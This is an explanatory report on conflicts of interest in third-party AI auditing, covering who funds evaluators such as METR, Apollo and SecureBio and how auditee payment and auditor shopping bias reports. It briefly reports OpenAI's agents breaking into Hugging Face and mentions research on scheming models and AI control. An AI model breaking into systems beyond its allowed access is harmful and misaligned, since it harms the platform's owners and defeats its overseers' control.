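# Independence and conflicts of interest in third-party AI validation and auditing

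## What is a third-party AI assessment, and what counts as a conflict of interest?

A third-party AI assessment is an examination of an AI system, or of the company that develops it, by an organisation that is neither the developer nor its customer. The assessor may be a government institute, a non-profit research group, an accounting or security firm, or a start-up that specialises in assessments. The work ranges from a few days of testing a chatbot through its public interface to months of reading a company's internal documents and interviewing its staff. Developers now often quote outside findings in their system cards, the reports they publish on a model's tests and risks. In a White House accord of September 2026, six large American technology companies committed to hiring outside auditors.

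The value of a third-party assessment depends on the assessor having nothing to gain from a particular result. An assessor has a conflict of interest when a stake of its own, or a tie to the developer, could bias its judgement. The conflict exists whether or not its judgement is actually biased, so pointing one out does not accuse the assessor of dishonesty.

### First, second and third parties

The standard vocabulary comes from ISO and IEC, international bodies that write rules for product testing. Their *Conformity assessment* (2020) sorts checks by who performs them. A first-party check is done by the provider of the thing being checked, as when a developer's own safety team tests a model before launch. A second-party check is done by someone with a user's interest in it, such as a hospital trying out a model before signing a contract. A third-party check is done by a person or organisation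 that is independent of the provider and has no user interest. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, fits that description when it reviews a developer's safety claims.

ISO/IEC group investors with the provider, so an assessor that owned part of a developer would be making a first-party check. So would an outside consultant who acts on the provider's behalf and under its control. Regulators who protect consumers count as second parties because they represent users. Writers on AI mostly ignore the rule about regulators and call a government testing institute a third party.

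They also tend to drop the requirement of independence and use "third-party" for any outside organisation. This report uses the term the same way, so the phrase in a system card establishes only that the assessor is a separate body. Practitioners also disagree about which organisations count as second or third parties. In *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, a set of interviews from Fathom, which promotes independent checks on AI, Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN calls audit firms the "second party" and places the accreditors above them.

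### Evaluation, validation, audit and certification

An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, and it doesn't need a pass mark. The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have evaluated models before release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that this testing found safety problems that the developers then fixed.

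Validation is a check that a model is fit for a stated use. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Fathom about a client that worried its AI assistant for drivers would distract them. No existing test covered that risk, so her team had to invent one. A product that is acceptable for adults may not be acceptable for under-18s, so validating it for one group does not validate it for the other.

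An audit is an examination of a system or organisation against criteria set before the work starts, ending in a conclusion that others can rely on. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report, in which Anthropic assessed the risk of sabotage by its own models, among the first real audits of a leading AI company. They place the review at the lowest of their four levels of assurance, where auditors accept much of what the company tells them without verifying it. Three METR staff members co-wrote the paper, so they were assessing their own organisation's work. The title page discloses their affiliation.

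Certification is a formal statement by a third party that an organisation or product meets set requirements. SIST's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the Slovenian edition of the ISO/IEC vocabulary, uses the word only for third parties and calls the same statement from a first party a "declaration". In AI, a certification body might examine how a developer manages risk against ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, and issue a certificate. The certificate covers the management system, so a company could hold one even if no outsider had ever tested its newest model.

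These activities overlap, since an audit can use evaluations as evidence and can end in a certificate. Researchers also define auditing differently. *Public vs Private Bodies*, a 2024 comparison of auditing in nine industries by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, includes exploratory evaluations under "audit", while Brundage and colleagues reserve "frontier AI auditing" for work with deep access to non-public information. When a press release mentions an audit, the first things to check are its criteria and scope.

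In banking, "model validation" means a review of a model, such as a credit-scoring formula, by people who did not build it and have no stake in its approval. American supervisors set out this expectation of independence in 2011 in guidance known as SR 11-7. The validators usually work for the same bank as the builders but answer to different managers, so "independent validation" at a bank need not involve an outsider. In ISO/IEC terms, such an in-house review is a first-party check if the bank built the model and a second-party check if the bank bought it.

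The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced SR 11-7 in April 2026. The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI but applies to other AI models, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. KPMG (2026) expects the agencies to ask for information on the excluded models.

### Independence in fact and in appearance

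The accounting profession has thought about conflicts of interest for longer than the AI field has, and its definitions are the most precise available. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA), which writes the profession's international code, divides independence into two parts.

Independence in fact, which the code calls independence of mind, means that the assessor reaches a conclusion without yielding to influences that compromise professional judgement. Independence in appearance means that there are no circumstances so significant that "a reasonable and informed third party" would probably conclude that someone's integrity or objectivity had suffered. This hypothetical observer need not be an accountant, but understands the subject and weighs all the facts that the accountant knew or should have known. A large undisclosed shareholding is enough to compromise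 independence in appearance, but a rival's insinuation on social media is not.

Independence in fact and independence in appearance do not always coincide. A tester who owns shares in a developer but still writes a damning report on its new model is independent in fact, though she does not appear to be. Another tester may have no visible tie to the developer but leave out an awkward result because he hopes for a job there, so he only appears independent. Outsiders cannot inspect a tester's state of mind, so they have to judge by appearances, and rules on independence mostly regulate those.

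ISO/IEC make a different distinction, between independence (freedom from another organisation's control) and impartiality (objectivity about the outcome). Both terms are useful because someone like the job-seeking tester can be free of the developer's control and still care how the test comes out.

### The five threats

IESBA sorts whatever might undermine an accountant's judgement into five categories of "threat". All five carry over to AI.

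- Self-interest: a financial or other interest may sway the assessor. Many experts on the most capable AI models hold equity in the companies that build them, as Brundage and colleagues observe, and an auditor with shares in the developer stands to lose money if the report delays a launch.
- Self-review: the assessor has to judge its own earlier work. A consultancy that helped a developer write its safety policy, and later audits the company against that policy, can find a flaw only by admitting that it made one.
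- Advocacy: the assessor has promoted the client's position so far that objectivity suffers. An evaluator who argues a developer's case before legislators in the spring is badly placed to test its model in the autumn.
- Familiarity: a long or close relationship makes the assessor too sympathetic, or too ready to accept the client's work. The pool of technical experts is small, and a tester may well be reviewing the work of former colleagues.
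- Intimidation: pressure deters the assessor from acting objectively. Researchers who probe AI models risk losing access or facing legal threats, according to Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*. Perceived pressure counts as well as actual pressure, so the developer need not have threatened anyone.

One circumstance can create several of these threats at once. None of them automatically disqualifies an accountant. Under the code, the accountant judges whether the same reasonable and informed observer would consider the threat to be at an acceptable level. If it is too high, the accountant must remove the circumstance that causes it, apply a safeguard that reduces it, or decline the work.

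Fathom finds that the field of AI assessment lacks shared definitions of independence and conflict of interest, and that many evaluators have commercial relationships with companies whose systems they might evaluate. However, AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, now requires them to disclose potential conflicts, including financial dependence.

### Access dependence

An assessor needs to stay on good terms with a developer in order to see its future models. This need, which this report calls access dependence, is an especially strong source of pressure in AI.

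Older kinds of inspection depend much less on the assessed company's willingness to grant access. Company law commonly gives a financial auditor a right to see the books, and a laboratory that tests toasters can buy one in a shop. A private evaluator usually sees an unreleased AI model only if the developer agrees, and the developer decides how much of it the evaluator sees. Brundage and colleagues found that at the end of 2025 most evaluators had the same access as the public, and only a select few got early or privileged access, typically under confidential contracts with individually negotiated terms. An evaluator that loses this privileged access can produce much less that is worth reading.

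Waiting for the public release does not solve the problem, because some systems may only ever run inside the company. A tester may also need a version without safety guardrails to estimate the worst a model could do, and only the developer can supply that.

In the accountants' scheme, access dependence combines self-interest and intimidation. It is distinctive because it can arise without any payment. A non-profit evaluator that refuses all fees from developers still needs them to grant access for future evaluations. A fee that does not vary with the result is therefore only a partial remedy. Brundage and colleagues warn that an auditor might still believe that continued access depends on favourable findings.

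Adan and colleagues judge any evaluator's independence by asking whether it can choose what to test without the provider's approval, publish without restriction, continue from one model release to the next, and run hostile tests without risking its access. They applied a framework built on such questions to twelve evaluation projects in Africa. Groups that designed the tests but did not control the computing power, data, funding and model access had at most partial independence. This result follows partly from the definitions, because the framework includes secure access in its definition of independence, but it also shows how common this arrangement was in those projects.

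These concerns are inferred from incentives. An evaluator with strong incentives to be lenient may still report that a model is safe because it is safe. Access dependence makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether a favorable report reflects the model's safety or the evaluator's leniency.

### Who relies on the report

A soft report, one that understates what the assessor found or stops short of looking, costs its readers different things.

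The developer's board of directors needs to know about problems that its own staff may find hard to report. Brundage and colleagues describe internal pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early to meet a launch date. If the outside report also understates problems, the directors have no second source of information about them.

Most business customers and government buyers cannot test frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models) themselves, so they rely on a shared assessment. A lenient assessment leaves them running a system with faults they did not account for. It also weakens their position in court, where a credible audit might have helped show that they took reasonable care.

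Insurers use audits to tell careful developers from careless ones. Without that information, they must either refuse to cover both or charge both the same premiums, which makes careful developers subsidize careless ones. Regulators often lack the specialists to repeat an audit, so a lenient report can leave them believing that a company meets its obligations until an accident shows otherwise.

The public has the most at stake in an assessment but receives the least information about it. Under the scheme that Brundage and colleagues propose, the board and in some cases the regulator would receive the full report, while outsiders would get a summary of its scope, level of assurance and conclusions. There are good reasons to limit disclosure, including trade secrets and security. But people who read only the summary cannot tell whether the full report softened its findings, so they have to trust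 whoever wrote it. When that trust fails, the damage spreads beyond one company. Brundage and colleagues cite the Chinese milk scandal of 2008, after which distrust reached other producers and lasted for years.

### Independence, competence and access

Stein and colleagues list four separate characteristics of an auditor: independence, competence (skill in the kind of audit required), access (how much of the evidence the auditor can see, including data, technology, offices and staff) and resources. An independent auditor can still produce a poor report if it lacks any of the other three.

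An AI assessor needs independence, skill and access to the model, and can have any two without the third. A university group of excellent researchers with no ties to industry, who can use a model only through its public interface, may miss a danger that shows up only in the model's internals or in a version the company keeps for itself. An accounting firm with full access and strict rules on shareholdings may not know how to get a model to reveal a dangerous skill. The developer's own safety team has the skill and the access but isn't independent, because its employer wants to release the product.

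Improving one quality of an assessment can weaken another. Barring everyone who holds shares in an AI company from auditing would help independence, but Brundage and colleagues fear that it might leave too few qualified auditors. Deeper access usually means a closer relationship with the company that grants it. Stein and colleagues describe a similar trade-off between types of auditor. In their account, public bodies are more independent but slower to adapt, while auditors that the company selects are flexible but tend to be "lenient for re-selection". Stein and colleagues drew these profiles from the auditing literature and call them idealised, so the profiles are better used as hypotheses about a given auditor than as measurements.

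Published reports rarely let a reader check each quality separately. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports on frontier models from 2023 to 2025, some by developers and some by outsiders, giving 0 for no information on a topic, 1 for a minimum and 2 for full treatment. The reports averaged 1.25 on what the assessors had tested, 0.75 on who the assessors were, 0.35 on their access and resources, and 0.15 on how the developer or other client had chosen and paid them. The scores measure only disclosure, so a low score does not mean that the testing was bad or the tester compromised. Still, the seven reports by outside assessors (METR, the UK institute and the research group Apollo Research) all scored zero on selection and payment, which readers need to know about to judge the assessors' independence.

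## Who pays for outside testing of AI models today?

Finding out who paid an outside tester usually requires tracing the money through other records. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), does this for a large sample.

### Tracing the funders behind 75 system cards

The researchers matched every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards for frontier models to the organisation that ran it, and then to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations they mapped, 68% were internal, meaning that the developer had tested its own model. The remaining 166 or so average roughly two per system card. In these figures, a short quiz counts the same as a month of expert probing. They show how often developers cite outside evaluations, but not how much those evaluations affected decisions to release a model.

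The same few outside evaluators appear in the system cards of several developers. Brundage and colleagues likewise count only a small number of specialised private evaluators, including METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular, plus a few government agencies. The ICML paper also found that some outside evaluators get money from a developer whose models they help evaluate.

A small set of philanthropic, corporate and government funders supports the evaluators. In such a small field, some evaluators would share funders by chance, so researchers compared the actual funding with what chance alone would produce. They found it significantly more concentrated. This means a few funders could affect many evaluations at once, for example by withdrawing. It does not show that funders try to influence results, because donors choose grantees by topic and reputation, which would concentrate their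 money anyway.

The paper could only include ties that evaluators and funders disclose. Fees from developers are probably the largest omission, because contracts for early access are typically confidential. If so, the paper understates how often developers pay their own testers. Undisclosed donations might come from the same few donors or from new ones, so funding could be more or less concentrated than the paper suggests.

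Even organisations that publish their funding leave out some details. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists only donations of $70,000 or more on its *Funders* page and may omit contracts under $30,000. METR names pooled funds such as Longview Philanthropy among its supporters, which doesn't show whose money went into them.

### Five sources of income

| Source of money | Example | Who pays | What the money is for |
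|---|---|---|---|
| Fees from developers | SecureBio | AI companies, for some assessments | Testing models' biological capabilities and safeguards |
| Donations | Redwood Research | Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation | Research on keeping AI systems under control |
| Government budgets | The UK's AI Security Institute | The British government | Testing frontier models, some of them before release |
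| Venture capital | Apollo Research | The investment firm 50Y and others | Building products that monitor AI agents |
| Accounting and certification fees | A-LIGN | The company that wants the report or certificate | Checking security and management systems against a standard |

Many organisations have more than one of these incomes. Apollo, for instance, has investors, charges developers fees and still gets some donations.

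An evaluator that depends on fees has few potential customers, and any of them can decide not to buy. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes how the leading developers in this industry association use outside assessors. Developers may hire them "where appropriate", and each developer decides when that is and what timing and depth are most likely to produce useful results.

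Developers also pay for evaluation research jointly. In late 2023, they and philanthropic partners set up the AI Safety Fund with more than $10 million, partly to enable independent evaluations. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists projects chosen from over 100 proposals, including one at the University of Illinois on the cybersecurity risks of AI agents. Pooling the money makes each researcher less dependent on any one company, though part of it still comes from the industry under study.

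An evaluator funded by donations doesn't have to sell anything, but its income can be erratic. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an essay in the newsletter Inside the Black Box, reports from tax filings that Redwood's revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024. Redwood spent $2.9 million that year, drawing on its savings. The filings don't explain the drop, which may only mean that a grant cycle had ended. In November 2025 Coefficient Giving awarded Redwood $36.6 million, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. When an organisation has one large donor, a single decision can determine its budget for several years.

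Government money comes from outside the industry. The British institute, UK AISI, argues that outside evaluations gain legitimacy when evaluators have no conflicts of interest, including in choosing which risks to test. Governments also pay private evaluators, who may therefore depend partly on a state. For example, METR receives funding from UK AISI and has a contract to give technical assistance to the European AI Office, which oversees general-purpose AI models for the European Union.

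Certification firms such as A-LIGN charge the company they examine, as financial auditors do. Evaluators can also pay to be audited themselves. Apollo, for example, is seeking certificates for its information security and its management of AI, along with a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm assesses an organisation's security controls.

### Evaluators that charge developers under stated conditions

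SecureBio is a non-profit that works to prevent catastrophic pandemics, and one of its divisions tests whether AI models could help someone cause a pandemic. It asks some companies to cover the costs of an assessment and refuses money for other assessments. It promises to disclose in every public report whether it received funding. It also rules out any payment that depends on the results, and any organisational or financial control by a developer over its research.

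OpenAI covered SecureBio's costs for assessing GPT-5.5. SecureBio's published principles include no criteria for when to charge, so readers have to check each report to see whether it did. A payment that only covers costs leaves no profit, but it helps pay the testers' salaries.

Apollo Research, which tests whether models scheme (secretly pursue goals of their own), generally asks for more than its costs. In Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), the organisation requests "fair market value" for its work and argues that evaluators deserve fair pay, as in larger and older industries. It attaches these conditions:

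- Apollo's pay may not depend on the outcome of the work.
- Apollo takes no miscellaneous grants or investments from organisations that it evaluates or expects to evaluate.
- Staff with a financial interest in a developer stay out of that developer's evaluation.
- Apollo declines work that would misrepresent its research.

An evaluator that charges only its costs has less to gain from an extra contract. Charging a market price avoids subsidising a wealthy company and lets the evaluator build up reserves, which would allow it to quit a bad engagement. Nobody has compared the two approaches on similar work, so it isn't known which produces more candid reports.

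The two organisations differ more clearly on grants. In 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, gave SecureBio $17.2 million. The money is for SecureBio's Detection division, which looks for new pathogens in wastewater and nasal swabs. SecureBio restricts the grant to that division and gives its AI evaluation team separate leadership, budgets and deliverables. The grant does not limit what any part of SecureBio may publish.

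These arrangements keep OpenAI-linked money out of the testers' own budget, but SecureBio as a whole still has an interest in getting the grant renewed. The sum is large by SecureBio's standards. *SecureBio — General Support* records that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, awarded it $4 million over three years in November 2024, while the new grant funds work planned for a single year. Apollo's rule would forbid a comparable side grant from OpenAI itself, but it is less clear from the wording whether the rule would also cover a foundation that owns part of OpenAI.

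Apollo's position has changed since it published those norms. It began under a fiscal sponsor, a charity that lends its legal status to a new project, and Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* records an early grant. Two months after publishing the norms, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. It expected more demand for its research and evaluations than it could meet as a non-profit. According to Apollo Research's own account of 2025, it had by then run evaluations for all the major AI companies.

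Apollo's first round of venture capital, led by 50Y, pays for a separate product team building tools to monitor AI coding agents. Philanthropy still supports Apollo's governance and some of its research. To protect its purpose, Apollo reserved one of its three board seats for a "mission director" who is independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first mission director was Daniel Kokotajlo, known for his forecasts of AI progress. The other two directors can currently outvote the mission director. Apollo will add a second such seat if the board grows to six.

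Apollo's published conditions don't fully cover this new structure. They exclude investment from a developer that Apollo evaluates, but they don't mention investors who also own shares in a developer, or sales of monitoring tools to a company whose models Apollo tests. Such sales are plausible because Apollo is looking first for customers at the forefront of developing or using AI agents. The published conditions are only a partial account of Apollo's internal policy, so the full policy may address both omissions.

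### Donors with ties to developers

An evaluator that takes no fees may still depend on a donor who has a stake in a developer. Most accounts of this problem focus on Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Smith (2026) reported in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, have supplied most of the $7 billion the organisation has given away.

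Epoch AI, Redwood, SecureBio and Apollo have all received grants from Coefficient Giving, according to their own web pages. The donations with stated amounts on Epoch's page add up to about $50 million since 2022, of which about $48 million came from Coefficient Giving. That total excludes Epoch's income from clients, which include OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

METR is the exception. Its funding page doesn't list Coefficient Giving among its supporters, which include the Pew Charitable Trusts and the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, METR's predecessor received about $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022, and METR then sought other donors. So no single philanthropy pays for all the independent testing of AI.

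Estimates of Coefficient Giving's share of funding for the wider field are less reliable. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* puts it at 30 to 40% of all tracked funding for AI safety research, or about $336 million since 2017. The same essay later gives $336 million as the total Coefficient Giving has distributed to all causes since 2011, which can't be right if the actual total is $7 billion. The share may still be roughly correct, but it needs a better source.

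#### Investors and family ties

Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million. Anthropic (2021) names Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, as the lead investor and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, as a participant. All three men have also funded organisations that study AI companies, either directly or through their foundations. Epoch received $600,000 from Tallinn in January 2025. METR lists among its funding sources Schmidt Sciences (Schmidt's philanthropy) and grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn backs.

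METR's published ban on industry donations covers AI companies and their employees, but not early investors in a developer. Someone who invested in 2021 may no longer own shares, and owning shares doesn't give a donor control over a report.

Holden Karnofsky links several of these organisations. He co-founded Open Philanthropy, sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021 and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Anthropic has since hired him (Fortune, 2025). He was also once an unpaid adviser to METR. METR's *Holden Karnofsky* page discloses the marriage and, through it, a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found no evidence that his job at Anthropic has influenced Coefficient Giving's grants.

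Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires staff who investigate grants to list their close relationships and financial interests, and the organization's lawyers can recommend that someone step aside. Staff may not trade shares in companies on a restricted list. The public summary of the policy doesn't discuss the investments of the donors whose money the staff give away. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that "we're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation".

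A donor with a stake in Anthropic could gain from mild reports about Anthropic or harsh reports about its competitors. This matters for the best-known outside investigation of 2026, which began after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. OpenAI brought in Redwood and METR to analyse the breach, and Redwood's chief scientist and two METR researchers worked on OpenAI's premises for six days. Coefficient Giving had awarded Redwood a grant eight months before the breach, for research on AI control and on models that fake good behaviour in training. TNW therefore overstates the connection when it says the grant "bought the investigation". If the donor's ties to Anthropic had any effect, they would probably make Redwood harder on OpenAI, and OpenAI chose Redwood anyway.

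Ratings of AI companies raise a similar concern. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* identifies Tallinn as the main funder of SaferAI, a non-profit that scores developers on their safety practices and consistently ranks Anthropic first. SaferAI has also cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5, which an organisation trying to please an Anthropic investor would be unlikely to do. Neither fact settles whether the funding influences the ratings, because Anthropic could rank first on merit and still score badly. The claim about SaferAI's funding also rests on this one essay, which reports another figure carelessly.

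#### Donations from employees

The largest ties between donors and developers may be yet to come. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and many of its employees also plan to donate. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* estimated the co-founders' pledges at $37.8 billion in early 2026. Transformer's own main funder is Coefficient Giving.

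Some of this money could reach the organisations that check Anthropic's work. In February 2026 Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages the risks of its models. The new version recommends that major developers commission reviews from independent bodies with no financial interest in the developer. Karnofsky, who led the revision, has acknowledged that Anthropic's employees "could be a major source of donations" for non-profits that might do such reviews. A non-profit that relied on those donations would own no part of Anthropic, so it could meet a narrow reading of the financial-interest criterion even though its donors' wealth depends on the company.

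Evaluators differ in how they handle donations from AI company employees, and METR's rule has become stricter. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, once wrote that METR was open to donations from some of these employees if the donations made up less than half of its funding and did not come from senior decision-makers. In March 2026 METR told Transformer that it refused money from AI companies, their executives and the people it works with directly on major risk decisions, and that in practice it was usually much stricter. METR now accepts no donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. Transformer found no published policy on such donations at three other non-profits, the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI.

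A further risk, according to TNW, is that if shares in AI companies become the main source of money for examining those companies, a crash would shrink the budget for scrutiny just when the need for it might be growing. So far this is a forecast, since Moskovitz and Tuna's Facebook fortune has paid for most of Coefficient Giving's work to date. The widely quoted estimate of $40 billion a year in new giving covers every cause from malaria to the arts, and it assumes that both Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares on a stock exchange. A listing would make it easier for donors to sell their shares before they give. An evaluator whose donor had sold all their shares and paid several years' support in advance would have much less reason to care about the share price.

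## How can payment by the audited company distort an assessment?

Under the auditee-pays model, the audited company selects and pays its auditor. SecureBio and Apollo refuse contingent fees, meaning payment that depends on what an assessment finds, which removes the most direct incentive to favour the company. But the company can still choose its auditor, decide whether to rehire it and negotiate what it may publish. These powers can make a report too favourable even when everyone involved is honest.

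### Repeat business

An auditor who finds a serious fault can report it plainly or soften it. If the auditor cares only about money, softening pays when

q × V > p × L

The left side is the auditor's expected cost of candour, where q is the added chance of losing the client after a bad report and V is the value of future work for that client. The right side is the expected cost of softening the report, where p is the chance that someone exposes the softening and L is what the auditor loses if that happens.

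In an invented example, an auditor expects $3 million in future profit from a developer (V) and thinks a critical report would add 40 percentage points to the chance of losing it (q). The auditor puts the chance of being caught softening the report at 5% (p) and the resulting loss at $20 million (L). An honest report then costs the auditor an average of 0.4 × $3 million = $1.2 million, while a softened one costs 0.05 × $20 million = $1 million. The auditor gains slightly by softening the report, but a modest change in any one of these four values could reverse the result.

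| Term | Value in the example | Break-even value | Remedies that change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| q, added chance of losing the client | 0.4 | 0.33 | A fixed contract that the client can't cut short; a regulator that assigns auditors |
| V, value of future work | $3 million | $2.5 million | A ban on selling other services to the client; a limit on years of service |
| p, chance of exposure | 0.05 | 0.06 | Inspections of auditors' files; protection for whistleblowers; repeat tests by someone else |
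| L, loss if exposed | $20 million | $24 million | Liability to people who relied on the report; loss of a licence |

Access dependence fits the same inequality, because V can include access to the developer's next model as well as future fees.

Auditors can also soften a finding only slightly. Few would call a dangerous model safe, but one might change "we could not rule this out" to "we found no evidence of this". Outsiders are unlikely to catch such a change. If p fell to 1%, the expected loss in the example would be only $0.2 million.

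Economists have studied a similar trade-off in credit rating agencies, which grade how likely an investment is to default and are usually paid by the issuer, the company selling the investment. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models agencies that earn fees for good ratings and lose reputation if a highly rated investment defaults. In the model, an agency is more likely to inflate ratings for issuers that bring it large or repeated business, which amounts to a higher V. It is also more likely to inflate ratings in booms, when more investors trust ratings without questioning them and defaults are less likely to expose inflated ratings.

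### Shopping among honest auditors

Auditor shopping means choosing an auditor, or choosing which report to publish, to get a favourable result. It can work even if every auditor is honest, because every measurement contains some error. Two careful teams may score the same model differently because they sampled different questions or because one team tried harder to draw out the model's abilities.

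Suppose a model should fail a safety test because its true score is one standard deviation of measurement error below the pass mark. If the errors are normally distributed, a single auditor will pass the model by chance 16% of the time. If the developer commissions three independent reports, the chance of getting at least one pass to publish is 1 − 0.8413³, or about 40%. With five reports, it is 58%.

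| Independent reports | Chance that the best one is a pass | Chance that their average is a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 3 | 40% | 4% |
| 5 | 58% | 1% |

A reader who saw all five reports and averaged them would pass the model only about 1% of the time. Extra testing therefore leaves readers better informed if the developer publishes every result, but worse informed if it publishes only the best one.

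More precise tests make shopping less effective. If the measurement error halved, the same model would lie two standard deviations below the pass mark, and five reports would include at least one pass 11% of the time. Shopping is also less effective when the auditors make similar errors, for example because they all use the same benchmark.

Bolton and colleagues describe a 2009 model by the economists Skreta and Veldkamp in which issuers can shop for a good rating even though agencies report truthfully. In the model, noisier information gives issuers more opportunity to do this and exploit naive investors. This is a bad sign for AI, since assessments of a general-purpose model's safety are likely to be noisy.

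In Bolton and colleagues' model, rating agencies can be dishonest and issuers can shop for ratings. Each investment is equally likely to be good or bad, and an agency gets an imperfect signal of its quality. The issuer sees the proposed rating before deciding whether to pay for its publication. Sophisticated investors take this into account and draw conclusions from a missing rating, while trusting investors take published ratings at face value. Under a broad range of assumptions, the model's market works less well with two agencies than with one. A second agency could give investors more information, but it also gives the issuer another chance to get a flattering rating.

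That result bears on proposals for independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a government would license to check developers against specified safety outcomes. Supporters expect competition between IVOs to improve standards. But AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* points out that, under the current proposals, developers would typically select and pay the IVO that certifies them. Connecticut's pilot scheme allows the state to approve up to five IVOs. If a developer could apply to all five and not disclose the refusals, it would have the same advantage as in the table.

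Payment in advance solves only part of the problem. In Bolton and colleagues' model, an agency that gets its fee before proposing a rating has no reason to inflate it, but the issuer can still withhold the rating and hire another agency. Preventing this would require the issuer to disclose every rating it requested. Even then, a developer could study evaluators' past reports and hire the one whose methods suit its model, so that it never has a report to hide. Advance payment may also weaken an agency's incentive to invest in accuracy, so Bolton and colleagues suggest oversight of its methods.

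Selective reporting can inflate AI benchmark scores even without rival auditors. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market in which AI companies compete on these scores. Each round produces a new noisy measurement, but a company's published score changes only if the new one is higher. The published score is therefore the best of a growing number of attempts, as when a developer privately tests several versions of a model for a leaderboard. Dave and colleagues assumed this behaviour to mimic public reporting, so their simulation isn't evidence of how often it happens.

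### Low first fees

Auditors sometimes bid less for a new client than the first audit will cost them. DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor independence, 'low balling', and disclosure regulation*, offered an explanation that assumes an auditor learns about a client during the first audit, which makes later audits cheaper. Simunic and Stein (1986) described and criticised this explanation in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*.

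Suppose a first audit of a developer costs any firm $1 million, and a second audit by the same firm costs $0.7 million. In the second year, a rival would have to charge $1 million to cover its costs, so the existing auditor can charge almost as much and make a profit of about $0.3 million. All the bidders foresee this profit, so competition drives the first-year fee down to $0.7 million. Over two years the winner just covers its costs, ignoring interest. If the client leaves after the first year, the auditor loses $0.3 million.

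The pressure on the auditor comes from the profit on later audits, which is part of V in the softening inequality and which the client can take away. The discount doesn't create this pressure, because the auditor has already spent that money and can't recover it by refusing the next contract. A minimum price for first audits would therefore do little for independence. The auditor would start without a loss but would still have $0.3 million to protect in the second year.

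Simunic and Stein objected that nobody had shown a substantial learning curve in auditing, but low first fees and weaker independence may not require one. *A multiperiod model and experimental evidence of independence* derives both by assuming instead that auditors vary in cost and quality, and that an existing auditor and its client know more than outsiders about how these will change. The study also tested the model in laboratory markets, where people trade under controlled rules.

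AI evaluation probably has a learning curve. On a first contract, the evaluator must negotiate secure access, connect its testing software to the developer's systems and learn whom to ask about what. Much of this work carries over to the next model, although a new type of model can make old tests useless.

### Bias that the auditor does not notice

The softening inequality describes an auditor who knows the truth and decides whether to tell it. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) proposes a different account, moral seduction theory, in which professionals are often unaware of how far conflicts of interest have compromised them.

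Some of the evidence comes from three experiments in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010). In the first, 139 auditors at a large accounting firm read five cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half were asked to imagine that the company had hired them as its auditor, and half that they were working for an outside investor. Those imagining they worked for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the other group, a difference that chance alone would rarely produce.

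There was no real client, and nobody's pay depended on the answers. The participants also had reason to be careful, because the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias" and they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that had just closed after a scandal. However, the experiment had no neutral group, so it can't show whether the company's auditors were too lenient or the investor's advisers especially strict. When the participants worked out the right figures for themselves, the company's auditors again leaned towards the company, but the difference was not statistically significant.

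The second experiment tested whether people could drop a bias when they had a reason to. Its 112 volunteers worked in groups of four, with a buyer and a seller of a fictional company and an adviser for each. After advising their clients, the advisers gave the experimenters a private valuation. They earned a bonus if it came within $3 million of the value set by a panel of professors, which was $14 million. The sellers' advisers valued the company at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million.

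Some advisers received a flat fee, some earned more if their client got a better price, and some depended on the client for future business. These differences had no significant effect on the private valuations, and advisers on a flat fee were biased too. But the experiment had only about nine advisers for each combination of client and pay, so it could easily have missed a real effect of pay.

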